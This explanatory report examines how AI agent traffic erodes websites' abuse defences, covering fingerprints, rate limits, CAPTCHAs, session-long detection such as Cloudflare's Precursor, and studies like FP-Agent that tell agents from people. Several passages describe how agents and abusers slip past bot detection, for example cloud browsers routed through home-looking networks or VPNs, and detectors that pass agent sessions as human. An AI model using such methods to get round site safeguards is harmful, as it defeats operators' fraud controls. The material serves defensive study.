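# How agent traffic erodes existing trust and safety infrastructure

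## What abuse defences assume about their visitors

Trust and safety is the work of keeping fraud, spam, abuse and fake accounts off an online service. On a large site, this work is done by analysts, engineers and moderators, and by software that screens most visitors before any staff member sees them. Engineers designed much of that software around human limits, at a time when nearly every customer was a person at a keyboard or phone. A defence makes a human-pace assumption when it relies on people being slow, costly to hire, limited in attention, or physically present in only one place at a time.

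AI agents lack most of these limits. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads pages and chooses its next actions towards a goal. A November 2026 position paper from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many of the world's websites, describes agents that never tire, do many things in parallel and "put up with friction no person would" (quoted in Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). Much of the web, including how sites plan their capacity, is built on the assumption that visitors have human limits.

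### Four visitors to one shop

An online running-shoe shop might have a rival whose program fetches the price of every shoe once an hour. That program is a scripted bot, which means it follows fixed steps written in advance. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simple scrapers, which download the raw page without opening a browser, from automation frameworks, which steer a real browser through scripted clicks and often get stuck on a puzzle the script wasn't written to handle.

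An AI agent is given a goal, such as finding size 42 trail shoes for under $100, rather than a script of links to follow. A redesigned menu therefore won't necessarily stop it.

A delegated agent is an AI agent that acts for a particular person, often inside that person's account. For example, a customer, Ana, asks her assistant to reorder her last pair, and the assistant signs in as Ana and pays with her saved card. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots are consumer products of this type.

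A declared agent identifies itself to the shop, usually in the user-agent header, a line of text that normally identifies the browser. Anyone can copy that line, so some operators also prove their agent's identity by signing its requests cryptographically under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard.

These labels overlap. Ana's assistant is a delegated agent whether or not it declares itself, and a thief with Ana's password can run an AI agent too. On the first request, the two agents may look much the same. A single visit can also involve both a person and an agent. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe shoppers who browse for themselves and then leave the checkout to an assistant.

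### The layers a visitor meets

Before the first page loads, the shop sees a visitor's network address and browser fingerprint, the set of software and device details that a browser reveals. During the visit it can add a behavioural fingerprint, the pattern of typing, scrolling, pointing and timing. It can also impose a rate limit, a cap on how many actions one source may take in a given time. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests a second but might allow a hundred from an address that many people share. All these traffic signals assume one person on one device, clicking at human speed from a fairly stable place. Abusers have long undermined the assumption about place with residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households.

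A site that is unsure about a visitor may then present a challenge, such as the familiar CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A CAPTCHA assumes that somebody is looking at the screen, and that an abuser who wants to pass ten thousand times must pay people to solve ten thousand tests. Proof-of-work challenges are an exception because they make the visitor's computer carry out a calculation, so an abuser must pay for computing instead of human attention.

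Sign-up checks require a working email address or phone number and perhaps a short wait. They rely on each account taking a person a few minutes to open, so that most people will open one and hardly anyone will bother with fifty. Account farming, the creation and upkeep of many fake accounts for use or sale, is profitable only if the farmer can spend much less time than that on each account.

At login the shop guards against credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords stolen from one site on other sites. The aim is account takeover, which means gaining control of someone else's account. A common check flags "impossible travel", two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have made the trip in the time between them. Login checks assume that the account's owner is one person in one place, using a familiar device. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for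 AI agents* lists further examples, including the session timeout, which assumes that people walk away from their screens. Gradient invests in companies that build such agents, so it has an interest in finding these checks outdated.

Payment screening scores an order by the card's history, the delivery address and how the buyer browsed the shop. It assumes that the buyer is the cardholder and browses and hesitates as human shoppers do. A suspicious order may trigger step-up verification, an extra identity check that the shop makes only before a risky action, such as sending goods to a new address.

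Customers also write reviews and vote on them. Moderation software looks for repeated text and bursts of posting, on the assumption that writing takes effort and that fifty differently worded reviews therefore come from about fifty people. As long as writing takes effort, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which many accounts pose as independent people but are secretly run together, takes a lot of work. Staff review the reports, appeals and refund disputes that software cannot settle. Human review depends on complaints arriving no faster than people can be bothered to write them.

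### When a defence erodes

Each layer can fail in two directions. A false positive is a legitimate visitor whom the shop treats as abusive. A false negative is an abusive visitor whom it lets through. As rates:

- false positive rate = legitimate visitors refused ÷ all legitimate visitors
- false negative rate = abusive visitors admitted ÷ all abusive visitors

An operator can nearly always lower one rate by loosening or tightening a rule, but this raises the other. A change in either rate is therefore informative only if the rules have stayed the same.

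Error rates miss something, though, because many defences work by price. Fayolle and colleagues note that attackers hire CAPTCHA farms, where underpaid workers solve the puzzles by hand. A determined spammer could get through even before any program could solve the puzzle, and the CAPTCHA was still useful because every pass cost money. So a second measure is necessary:

- cost ratio = an abuser's cost per successful action ÷ a legitimate user's cost per successful action

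A defence erodes when either error rate rises at unchanged settings, or when the cost ratio falls. Suppose a puzzle takes a customer ten seconds, and a spammer pays a worker a fifth of a cent to solve it. If a model then solves it for a fiftieth of a cent, the ratio falls to a tenth of what it was, even if exactly the same visitors get in. The ratio also falls if the shop switches to a puzzle that takes customers thirty seconds but costs the spammer no more.

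*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a way to check that a visitor is a language-model agent and not a plain script. According to the paper, the check is useful if the added cost changes the economics of large-scale abuse without overburdening agents doing normal tasks. The paper also identifies a weakness that applies to most challenges. If passing once covers many actions, an abuser can spread the cost of passing over all of them.

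More abuse can get through a defence that has not become weaker. DataDome, which sells bot protection, measured 124% more malicious bot traffic on its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026, against 13.2% more human traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). A filter with a constant false negative rate would have let through more than twice as much abuse at the end of that year as at the start.

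The operator also has to decide who counts as legitimate, because blocking Ana's assistant is correct if the shop's terms forbid agents but a false positive if the shop welcomes them.

### Why "automated" once meant "abusive"

As a shortcut, many abuse defences checked whether a visitor was automated and used the answer to decide whether it was abusive. Lee and Elmore, who work on bot detection at Cloudflare, recall the old rule of thumb that bots are bad and humans are good.

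The rule worked tolerably because ordinary customers had little reason to write a program to buy one pair of shoes. People who did write programs often wanted volume, such as thousands of accounts, thousands of password guesses, or a whole shoe release to resell. The welcome exceptions were few and well behaved, so, as Fayolle and colleagues describe, an administrator could keep a fairly stable list of known crawlers such as Googlebot and block anything else that looked odd. The rule was never exact, because fraudsters can also work by hand.

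Delegated agents weaken the assumption that automated visitors are abusive, because customers now automate as well. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection, classified 77.4% of the AI agent sessions it saw between July and September 2026 as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of known bot sessions. On those figures, a shop that blocks known bots is wrong in about 8 of every 100 blocks, and one that blocks AI agents is wrong in about 77. If agents made up a tenth of automated sessions and known bots the rest, a rule against all automation would be wrong in about 15 of every 100 blocks, up from 8 when all the sessions came from known bots. Arkose's own classifier decided which sessions were legitimate, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large enough that it could remain even if many sessions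 were misclassified.

How much the shortcut is still worth depends on whose traffic one looks at:

- In Thales's data for 2025, bad bots made up 40% of all traffic and bots of every sort 53%, according to eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*. About three quarters of automated traffic was therefore malicious.
- DataDome's shares for July 2025 to June 2026, given in PPC Land's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026), work out at about 58%.
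- HUMAN Security found the rates of benign and malicious automation in 2025 only half a percentage point apart, according to PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical*.

Automation remains a reason for suspicion, but it is far too weak to justify a block. Simple bots were still the largest group in a 30-day sample of DataDome's bad bot traffic, so abuse as a whole has not moved to language models.

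### How much agent traffic there is, and what it does

Published figures for "AI traffic" mix three activities that Fayolle and colleagues separate: crawling to collect training data, fetching a page to answer a chatbot user's question, and agentic visits, in which a program browses and acts. Crawlers dominate the totals. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers made almost half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Agentic browsers, DataDome's term for agents that work through a browser, made 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of the quarter's average monthly AI total.

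In its annual report, published in September 2026, DataDome attributes 73.41% of requests on its customers' sites to people, 15.42% to bad bots, 9.93% to good bots and 1.25% to AI agents, again in the broad sense that includes crawlers. If browser-driving agents make up 0.7% of that AI traffic, they account for very roughly one request in ten thousand. The 1.25% and 0.7% figures come from different periods, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

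Growth is fast from that low base. Agentic browsers made only 12.5 million requests in August, while Muse, which became fully available on September 22, made 29.1 million in its first twelve days. Monthly AI bot traffic to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, before Muse was generally available.

Most of what agents do is harmless. Cequence, also a bot-protection company, examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in 85% of these visits the agent only read pages or compared products. In roughly one in seven, or some 40,000 visits, the agent went on to log in, manage an account, or make a booking or a purchase, where a mistake could cost somebody money. DataDome's sample of Muse traffic is broadly in line, with 8.9% of requests reaching login, payment, account-creation,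 cart or form pages, though the two percentages should not match exactly because DataDome counted requests rather than visits.

*Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, has seen a related change among crawlers. Verified AI crawlers, including ChatGPT's, have moved from reading pages with GET requests towards frequent POST requests, which send a site something to act on, such as a login or an item for the cart. Online shops received 44.8% of the AI bot POST requests in a 30-day analysis. When Zorz asked which actions the requests performed, Akamai did not give a breakdown. It is therefore unclear how many were attempts to buy something, because many sites also use POST for search boxes and filters. A shop can use its own logs to distinguish purchases from searches.

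### Why the published shares disagree

DataDome puts automated traffic at about 26.5% of requests, while Cloudflare's figure for one week in June 2026 was 57.4%. The two companies count different requests at different points. Cloudflare counts requests for HTML pages at the edge of its network. DataDome counts requests on its customers' sites, and about 60% of those customers already have another company's basic bot filter in front of them, which removes many bots before DataDome can count them. DataDome calls its figure a conservative lower bound. PPC Land says the figure could also be too high, because sites that pay for bot protection may attract more attacks than the rest of the web. Figures from the same company also vary with the definition. Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* puts bots at nearly a third of "all Internet activity".

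What a figure on agent traffic counts matters as much as which customers were sampled. Arkose found that 65.2% of its customers had seen agents on logins, registrations or checkouts, but that percentage doesn't show how many agents each customer saw. Similarly, Muse appeared in some quantity at more than half of the customers Cequence studied, but the headline of Lagonsin's *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic* (2026) could be read as saying that Muse made up half of their traffic. Visitors can also be misclassified, since an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser may be counted as a person, and a password thief's bot can use a well-known agent's name.

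Every company behind these counts sells products that the counts help to market. Cequence published its Muse findings alongside a new tool for controlling agents. When Cloudflare launched Precursor, its session-monitoring product, it also claimed that bots make most web requests, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. The research firm Forrester now rates eight vendors of "bot and agent trust management", and DataDome advertises its place among the leaders. Large bot counts help vendors sell blocking, and a high share of legitimate agents helps them sell the finer sorting they now offer. These incentives don't make the figures false. But a trend within one vendor's data is better evidence than a comparison between vendors, because the method stays roughly constant, though even a trend can shift when the vendor's customers change.

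## Telling agents from people and from scripted bots

A shop can treat Ana's assistant differently from Ana, or from a rival's price scraper, only if it can tell them apart. Lagonsin reports Arkose Labs data in which 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate carried no verified identity. The shop can recognize an agent whose operator signs its requests, but few operators do. It has to classify all other visitors from the traces their visits leave.

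### How a site scores a session

A site's first evidence about a visitor is the network address of the connection. The site can look up whether that address belongs to a home internet provider, a mobile carrier or a data centre. Few people browse from a data centre, so a data-centre address is some evidence of automation.

Before a page loads, the browser and the server agree on how to encrypt their traffic, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The browser starts by listing the encryption methods it supports, and different software sends different lists. This makes it easy to catch a simple script that copies Chrome's user-agent header but sends a list that Chrome never sends. Cloudflare classes the IP address and the handshake as passive signals, which a site receives without running any test.

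Once the page loads, a script in it can read the browser fingerprint, which includes the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, graphics hardware and number of processor cores. A single odd detail is rarely conclusive, because real people sometimes have unusual computers, but a combination of details that don't fit together is stronger evidence of automation.

The script collects the behavioural fingerprint last because it has to wait for the visitor to act. It records when the pointer moves, when each key is pressed and released, and how the page scrolls.

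Detection software combines these signals into a score, and the site's rules determine whether to admit, challenge or refuse a request based on that score. According to Lee and Elmore, Cloudflare labels a request "definitely automated" if it matches a proven bot fingerprint, and "likely automated" if a statistical model predicts that it is automated.

An agent that runs in its user's own browser inherits most of this evidence from the user, while an agent in a cloud browser brings its own:

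| Signal | Agent in the user's own browser | Agent in a cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The user's home or office | A data centre, or whatever network the operator routes traffic through |
| TLS handshake | The same as the user's | That of the cloud browser, often ordinary Chrome |
| Browser fingerprint | The user's screen, fonts, graphics and time zone | The cloud machine's, often the same on every visit |
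| Cookies and logins | The user's, on a device the site may already know | None until the user or the agent signs in |
| Typing, pointing and scrolling | The agent's | The agent's |

An agent's cloud browser can look like a home user's browser to the site it visits. *How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a three-day test in October that sent Meta's Muse through a small British website for looking up bin-collection days. Five browser sessions arrived from four networks in Southern California, all of which looked like home connections, and nothing in the headers named the agent. The browser's language and time zone were British, like Loosemore's own. Sites can't rely on that mismatch with the Californian addresses to spot Muse, because traffic from its Mac app comes from the user's own address, and then all three details agree. Lagonsin reports that Cequence similarly found Muse running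 real Chrome browsers in the cloud and sending their traffic through a consumer VPN, a service that replaces a user's network address with another.

Graphics rendering was a better clue. Every Muse session reported software rendering, in which the main processor draws the page, while every human device in the comparison reported a real graphics card. Loosemore used one Muse account, was the only person doing the human lookups, and calls the work quick and dirty, so the clue may fail on other agents or on the next version of Muse. It would also misidentify some people as agents, such as office workers on remote desktops.

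When Loosemore let Muse choose its own method, Muse fetched the answer through the site's API, the interface meant for other programs, without opening the web page. It identified itself when asked. A page script records nothing on such a visit, so behavioural detection covers only agents that use a site as a person would.

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

If an agent runs in its user's browser, only its behaviour can distinguish it from the user. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) made the first controlled comparison of how agents and people behave on the same pages. They built a decoy website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. Seven agents ran 1,000 trials each, divided among the tasks. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and Anthropic's Claude extension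 for Chrome), and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Fifty-six students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers.

The researchers turned each session into 418 browser measurements and 50 behavioural ones. They trained a classifier on four fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest, where it had to label each visitor as human or as one of the seven agents. They scored it with F1, which combines two rates:

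- precision = sessions correctly labelled as a class ÷ all sessions that received that label
- recall = sessions correctly labelled as a class ÷ all sessions that belong to the class
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. With several classes, researchers usually compute F1 for each class and average the scores.

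Browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 of 0.82, behaviour alone gave 0.9994, and the two together gave 1.0. Most of the fingerprint errors came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which all run on the user's machine. These three agents had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac, because the fingerprint came from the Mac.

The seven agents' behaviour was much easier to distinguish from people's. None of the agents moved the pointer across the page. It appeared at each button at the moment of the click, whereas a person's pointer leaves a continuous trail. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into form fields, and Claude normally filled a field in one step with no keystrokes. Manus, Skyvern and Browser Use did type, but with average gaps of less than a hundredth of a second between keys. People typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the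 last. The agents also scrolled in jumps. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

For comparison, the researchers put the site behind Cloudflare's free bot management and turned on both of its controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare also blocked some requests under the names of Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers, but these came from the companies' servers, and the agents in the local browsers kept working. The result may not apply to Cloudflare's fuller products, because the test covered only the free controls and predated the release of its session-long detection.

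The F1 of 0.9994 also doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a live site. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The classifier had evidently learned much about how each agent does a particular task, and a real shop has many pages unlike those used in the three tasks. Adding browser fingerprints raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97.

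That recovery may overstate how well the method works. The locally run agents used three lab computers and the students used their own, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise the lab's machines. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents may well share browser fingerprints in practice, though none did in their data, and Ana's assistant would run on the same laptop she uses.

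The test also included too few human sessions. A fifth of 546 sessions is about 109, and a detector that makes no mistakes on 109 human sessions could still have an actual false positive rate of nearly 3%, which would mean wrongly flagging close to 30,000 of every million human sessions. The students were also a narrow sample. Someone tapping on a phone leaves no continuous pointer trail, and a password manager fills in a field without keystrokes, so a rule that treats the absence of either signal as proof of an agent would flag ordinary customers.

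A site that wants to act before the visitor leaves also has to detect agents quickly. Detection from behaviour alone took about three minutes to reach its best accuracy, and most of the agents had finished their task by then. With browser fingerprints included, one minute was enough. Short visits are hard for other detectors too, because an efficient customer and an agent can look very alike over ten seconds. Akamai found that the people its model mistook for agents tended to have visited a page, clicked one link and left.

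Wang and colleagues found no sign that the seven agents actively avoid detection by default, and they expect the differences to shrink as agents move more like people. An abuser has more reason to hide than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons. ChatGPT Agent's changed during the study, probably because OpenAI updated the product.

### Detectors that know only "human" and "bot"

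The FP-Agent classifier was trained on examples of every agent it later had to recognise. Many detectors in use have only two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such a detector labels an agent. They trained four types of statistical model on human and bot sessions, then ran them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove a Chrome browser through ten tasks, such as filling in a form or logging in.

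| Type of detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees that vote | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, a sequence of trees that correct one another | 0% |

The researchers think XGBoost's perfect result was partly luck. The model had learned that missing scroll and mouse events suggest a bot, and the agent sessions happened to lack those events too. When the researchers added a third label, "agent", and examples of agent sessions, F1 for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs (three types of model and ten random splits of the data).

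Choudhary and colleagues attribute the improvement to the third label. But the new detectors were also trained on examples of agents, and the old ones weren't. The researchers acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data counted them as bots, though it couldn't then distinguish them from other bots. So a shop that refuses all automation mainly needs newer training data, while one that wants to admit Ana's assistant and keep out scrapers needs the third label.

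The detectors mostly picked up signs of the browser automation tool rather than the language model. The researchers had expected agents to pause, decide and then act in a burst, and they designed four measurements to capture that rhythm, but the detectors still caught every agent without them. Two other measurements, how often the pointer moved and how much the length of clicks varied, were enough to find every agent. Both reflect Playwright, the tool that carried Claude's commands to the browser, which doesn't produce the many small movements of a hand on a mouse. Detection still worked when the researchers made the pointer's movements more human within Playwright, but they expect it to miss agents that control a browser in other ways.

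Agents may still show the expected rhythm. Akamai sees gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse events, which it attributes to the model's thinking time. In the Playwright data, other signals were so strong that detection didn't need this rhythm.

The dependence on Playwright makes it harder to separate agents from scripted bots, because scripted bots use Playwright too. Choudhary and colleagues simulated all the bots in their data, drawing each measurement from a range that earlier research suggested. The study therefore can't rule out that a real scripted bot on Playwright would leave the same traces as Claude did. Its perfect score is better evidence that a site can tell agents from people than that it can tell agents from scripted bots.

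Even that comparison has a flaw. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs with only a mouse, so a detector could have scored well just by learning that visitors who type are agents. When the researchers removed every measurement tied to typing or scrolling, F1 for agents stayed at 1.000. The detector therefore didn't need typing or scrolling data, but people may still move a mouse differently in a puzzle than on a shopping page. FP-Agent is the stronger evidence here because its students did the same tasks as its agents, and it too found that agents leave no pointer trail.

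Almost all the mistakes the three-label detectors made were mixing up people and bots. They labelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions as bots, depending on the type of model. Because people are the largest group of visitors on most sites, even these low error rates can affect many sessions.

### Recognising the model behind the agent

Once a site knows that a visitor is an agent, it can sometimes work out which language model is choosing the actions. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded only clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. A classifier trained on these records identified the most recognisable model with an F1 of 96% on one set of tasks, and the least recognisable with an F1 of 45% on another. Random guessing would give about 7%. Timing was the most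 useful signal, and when the researchers varied the timing, the classifier did much worse until they retrained it.

All 14 models used the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness fell to near-chance accuracy on sessions from another. Training on both brought F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need example sessions for each pairing of model and harness, though the researchers found that about a third of their data was enough to train a good classifier.

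The classifier is less reliable with models that were not in its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise once its sessions were in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets because the classifier mistook it for a model it had been trained on.

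Lugoloobi and colleagues present this mainly as a danger to users, since a malicious site that recognises the model can choose an attack known to work on it. Recognising the model is less useful to a trust and safety team. The model's name might help the team group related sessions, but it doesn't distinguish Ana from a fraudster if both use Claude.

### Scoring the whole session

These studies give each session a single label, but control can pass between a person and an agent during a session. A shopper might browse for ten minutes and then have an AI assistant spend a minute checking out, in which case a check at login would detect only the shopper.

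Cloudflare's Precursor is an attempt to cover the time between checks. In the announcement, Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, explain that the company's existing challenge, Turnstile, runs nearly 3 billion times a day on pages such as logins and checkouts but leaves the rest of a visit mostly out of sight. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to 13 July 2026. The system works in four steps:

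1. Cloudflare adds a small script to the site's pages as they pass through its network.
2. The script notes the timing of pointer movements and key presses, when the visitor moves between fields, and whether the page is visible, and sends these notes back in batches.
3. Cloudflare's servers compare the notes with one another. Keystrokes should occur only when a text field is active, for instance, and pointer activity should fit with how long the page was visible.
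4. The results build up over the session and adjust the visitor's bot score. Refreshing the page doesn't reset them.

Cloudflare can recheck a visitor who passed an earlier challenge if the visitor's behaviour changes during the session. The site owner can have Precursor only observe in the background, or require visitors without a verified session to pass a challenge first.

Elmore and Wolters argue that it is much easier for a program to pass as human for a moment than for a whole visit. Human hands tremble, swing in arcs from the wrist and hesitate before a click, and adding random noise to a bot's movements doesn't reproduce this for long. If they are right, Precursor raises the cost ratio, because abusers have to build and maintain a better imitation while customers do nothing extra. But the argument applies only to visitors that pretend to be human. Ana's assistant doesn't pretend,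 so the site will detect it and then have to decide what to do.

Lee and Elmore later reported 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages. They say suspicious behaviour often starts in the middle of a session and sessions often pass from person to agent and back. These figures come from the company that sells Precursor, and they measure how widely customers use it, not how often its verdicts are right. The handovers also make suspicious behaviour harder to identify, because a sudden change from human to automated movement could mean that Ana passed the checkout to her assistant or that a thief's program took over her session.

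Session-long scoring also intrudes on privacy. CyberInsider calls Precursor a significant expansion of client-side monitoring, because the script goes into every HTML page of a participating site. Elmore and Wolters had already said that it captures the rhythm of typing but not which keys are pressed, and that Cloudflare doesn't tie the data to accounts or lasting profiles. The site still has to record how all its visitors move and type to find the few that are agents.

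### Comparing traffic across a whole population

Some agents stand out only as a group. In September 2026, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared at a major telecom carrier, according to Cequence data reported by Pogorelec. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The traffic came from what looked like ordinary desktop browsers, which signed in, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and put new ones in the cart.

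Then the browser's maker released an update. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, because people usually install updates at different times. In the unexplained traffic, the share on the new version went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. The most likely explanation is that one operator was running many browsers in the cloud and updated them all together.

This comparison could expose even an agent that imitates a person perfectly in each session, because the pattern exists only across thousands of sessions. But an analyst must first separate out a stream of traffic to compare with the rest, and the difference disappears once customers have installed the update. Agents that run in their users' own browsers update when the users do, so they wouldn't stand out. Cequence's case also rests on its own measurements at a single carrier, and the launch date is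 only circumstantial evidence of whose agent it was.

The detection system scored more than 270,000 transactions in this traffic as automated but not malicious, and the carrier monitored them instead of blocking them.

### Finding agents is not finding abuse

The carrier had to judge first that the traffic was automated and then that it was harmless. An agent detector helps only with the first judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 20,000 are run by agents, and that 2,000 of those agent sessions are abusive. The site's detector catches 99% of agent sessions, abusive or not, and wrongly flags 0.5% of human sessions. For simplicity, the example has no scripted bots, and all the people are legitimate.

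| Visitors | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 980,000 | 4,900 |
| Legitimate agents | 18,000 | 17,820 |
| Abusive agents | 2,000 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,700 |

Of the 24,700 flagged sessions, 1,980 (8%) are abusive. If the site blocked every flagged session, it would turn away more than 11 legitimate visitors for every abusive one. The detector is good at identifying agents, with a recall of 99% and a precision of 80%. A better detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would flag exactly the 20,000 agents, and only 10% of them would be abusive.

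The result depends on how much of the agent traffic is abusive. If every agent session that Arkose Labs did not classify as legitimate were abusive, 22.6% of agent sessions would be abusive, and the abusive share of flagged sessions in the example would rise to 18%. Arkose looks mostly at logins, registrations and checkouts, where abuse is concentrated, but agents spend most of their time elsewhere. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month went to product and search pages, not checkout.

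The share of agents among all visitors also matters, and 2% is a high estimate for many sites. If agents made up one session in ten thousand, roughly their share of requests in DataDome's data, the same detector would flag 99 agents and about 5,000 people. Only 2% of the flagged sessions would be agents of any kind. Even a small false positive rate therefore matters a great deal, and a hundred or so human test sessions are too few to measure it.

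Laboratory tests can hide the problem because they contain a far higher share of agents than a real site does. The share of agents caught can also be misleading. In one of Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, a detector that used a single measurement caught every agent by labelling every session as an agent. Its precision was 0.33 because a third of the test sessions were agents. On a site where agents make up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 0.02.

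Vendors of bot protection make the same distinction between automation and abuse. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* points out that agents that openly declare themselves show the same technical oddities as fraudulent ones, including synthetic browsers and inhumanly precise clicks. These oddities are therefore evidence of automation, not intent, and good agents differ from bad ones in what they do during the session. Cloudflare suggests that sites ask more specific questions, such as whether the traffic is an attack or whether they would expect this user to connect from a new country. Both companies sell tools for answering such questions, but the arithmetic supports their view.

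In an example from Cequence, reported in Lagonsin's article on Muse, the security team at a travel and hospitality company blocked the nearly one in five Muse requests that it judged abnormal and let the rest through. If an agent that normally checks the status of an order starts copying prices and stock levels for the whole catalogue, the site can stop the copying and still let the agent check the order. Whether a visitor is a person or an agent may not matter if the session only reads product pages, and the site can save its extra checks for actions that could cost somebody money.

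## Testing visitors with CAPTCHAs and other challenges

A challenge requires the visitor to provide something that abusers find hard to supply in bulk, such as human attention, a believable browsing history or computing time.

### What each kind of challenge charges

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) is a puzzle meant to require human perception. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its premise as economic, because it imposes a cost on anyone who opens accounts or fills in forms at machine speed. The page shows an image and an instruction, such as "click every bus", while the correct answer stays on a server. After the visitor answers, the browser receives a token and passes it to the site, whose server checks it with the CAPTCHA provider before opening the account or accepting the form.

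Invisible scoring favours visitors with a plausible browser history. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each visit using pointer movements, cookies, the device's history and browsing behaviour. The site sets the score below which it refuses a visit or checks further. Most visitors notice nothing. Someone who clears cookies or has just bought a laptop may have less history than an agent running in its user's browser.

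Proof of work requires visitors to use computing time. In the usual design, the server sends a piece of text, and the visitor's computer must find a number that, when combined with the text and run through a standard function, SHA-256, gives a particular kind of result. If the result must start with *n* zero bits, the computer needs about 2ⁿ guesses on average, so each extra bit doubles its work. The server needs one calculation to check the answer.

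Proof-of-work challenges cost abusers little. If a rented processor core costs 4 cents an hour (an invented but modest price), a one-second challenge costs about a thousandth of a cent, or $11 for a million passes. The site can make the calculation longer, but that delays customers with old phones more than abusers with rented servers. Fayolle and colleagues report that the makers of Anubis, a free proof-of-work tool, recommend combining it with stronger methods.

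### The price that human solvers set

CAPTCHA farms set a price for puzzle answers long before language models could read the puzzles. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, cite earlier measurements of these services: 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, with 80–90% of answers right the first time. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then:

- expected cost per pass = *c* ÷ *p*

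If an attempt costs 1 cent and succeeds 85% of the time, each pass costs about 1.2 cents. Paid workers will solve any puzzle that ordinary people can solve for roughly that price. A longer puzzle takes more of the worker's time but also more of every customer's, so the price of a pass relative to the burden on customers barely changes.

If no model could solve a puzzle, an abuser would hire people to solve it. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% of its puzzles at $6.02 per attempt, or about $102 per pass. People solved 98.8% of them in about 31 seconds each. At that speed, a million customers would spend about 8,600 hours solving one puzzle each.

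hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, defends them on similar grounds, arguing that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. That helps against abuse that earns very little each time. A charge of 1.2 cents would stop a spammer who makes a tenth of a cent per comment, but not a thief who can sell each stolen account for $5.

### Which defences stopped scripts and agents

Fayolle and colleagues built nine small websites behind different defences, plus one with no defence. Each page had a large clock, shuffled menu links and a code that changed on every visit. A tool got through if it filled in a three-field form and submitted it with that visit's code, which showed that it had used the live page and not a stored copy.

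Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits with twelve tools: three simple scrapers, three automation frameworks and six agents. The agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They tried several agents with more than one model or setting. The researchers also visited by hand and passed every defence.

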